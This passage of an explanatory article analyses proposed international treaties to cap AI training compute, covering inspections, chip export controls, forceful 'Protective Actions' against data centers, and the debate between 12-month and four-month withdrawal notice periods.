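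The comparison works less well for the version in which China has a veto and its own inspectors. China claims Taiwan as its territory but is not part of the three-way nuclear agreement. Under the AI draft, Chinese inspectors would have to visit any Taiwanese data center where a developer planned to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, and the council would oversee the monitoring of Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan might accept inspectors from an international agency more readily, but China would want to be sure that Taiwan's factories were not supplying chips to a secret American project.

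### Countries that stay out

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries outside the agreement. They would also need authorization to sell those countries other chips made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries, where monitors could watch how the chips were used.

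If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. Any member with credible evidence could act against another member or an outsider. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to treat a measured action as aggression.

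Enforcing the cap by force could start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that states already use force to stop dangerous weapons programs, citing the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They think stating the threat openly would deter violations and make abuse easier to recognize. Written limits on the use of force are better than none, but these would be hard to enforce against the strongest members. The council that reviews each attack afterwards would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

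The promise not to retaliate would also bind only members. A nuclear-armed country outside the agreement might see a strike on its data centers as the beginning of a wider attack. The draft relies on the right to self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where an armed attack occurs. It is doubtful that operating a data center that has not yet trained a dangerous model would count as one.

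Pressure short of an attack may not be enough. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The members of an AI agreement might therefore have to choose between tolerating a determined outsider and attacking it.

### Twelve months' notice or four

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a member could withdraw if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, as under the 1974 treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents during that time. Even then, the other members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with such strict withdrawal terms. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China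 permanently shut down each other's clusters.

In a paper for a 2026 workshop on AI governance, Finke recommends requiring only four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke considers a scenario in which China and the NATO countries have signed, some weaker states have not, and no member can switch off another's chips. One of the states outside the treaty then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. Finke wants members to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of that state. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt data center is 12 months, but the fastest construction of any leading AI data center so far took about four, so Finke chose four.

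A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to train larger models on the day the outsider's data center opened. A 12-month notice period would give the outsider an eight-month head start. Scher and colleagues would instead try to stop the outsider from getting the chips or finishing the building. Finke relies less on force, but the agreement could collapse as soon as one outsider became a serious competitor. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

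Finke's calculation suits a high cap, because it assumes that a run at the limit needs about as much computing as one American data center contributes to a leading model. An outsider could exceed 10^24 FLOP in 90 days with about 325 H100-equivalents, which would fit in an existing building. Four months' notice would also do little to protect the remaining members from a country that leaves, since that country would already have chips and trained staff and could use the time to prepare its next model. Finke accepts this risk partly because a government that sees no acceptable way out may break the agreement instead.

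### Steps before a worldwide cap

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their whole draft at once. In one path they describe, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and limited information sharing. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about data centers, and notify each other before large training runs. They would test ways to check chip use and negotiate a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP only after those steps.

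The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles the secure channels in this plan, but by the end of November they had not announced an exchange of data center locations.
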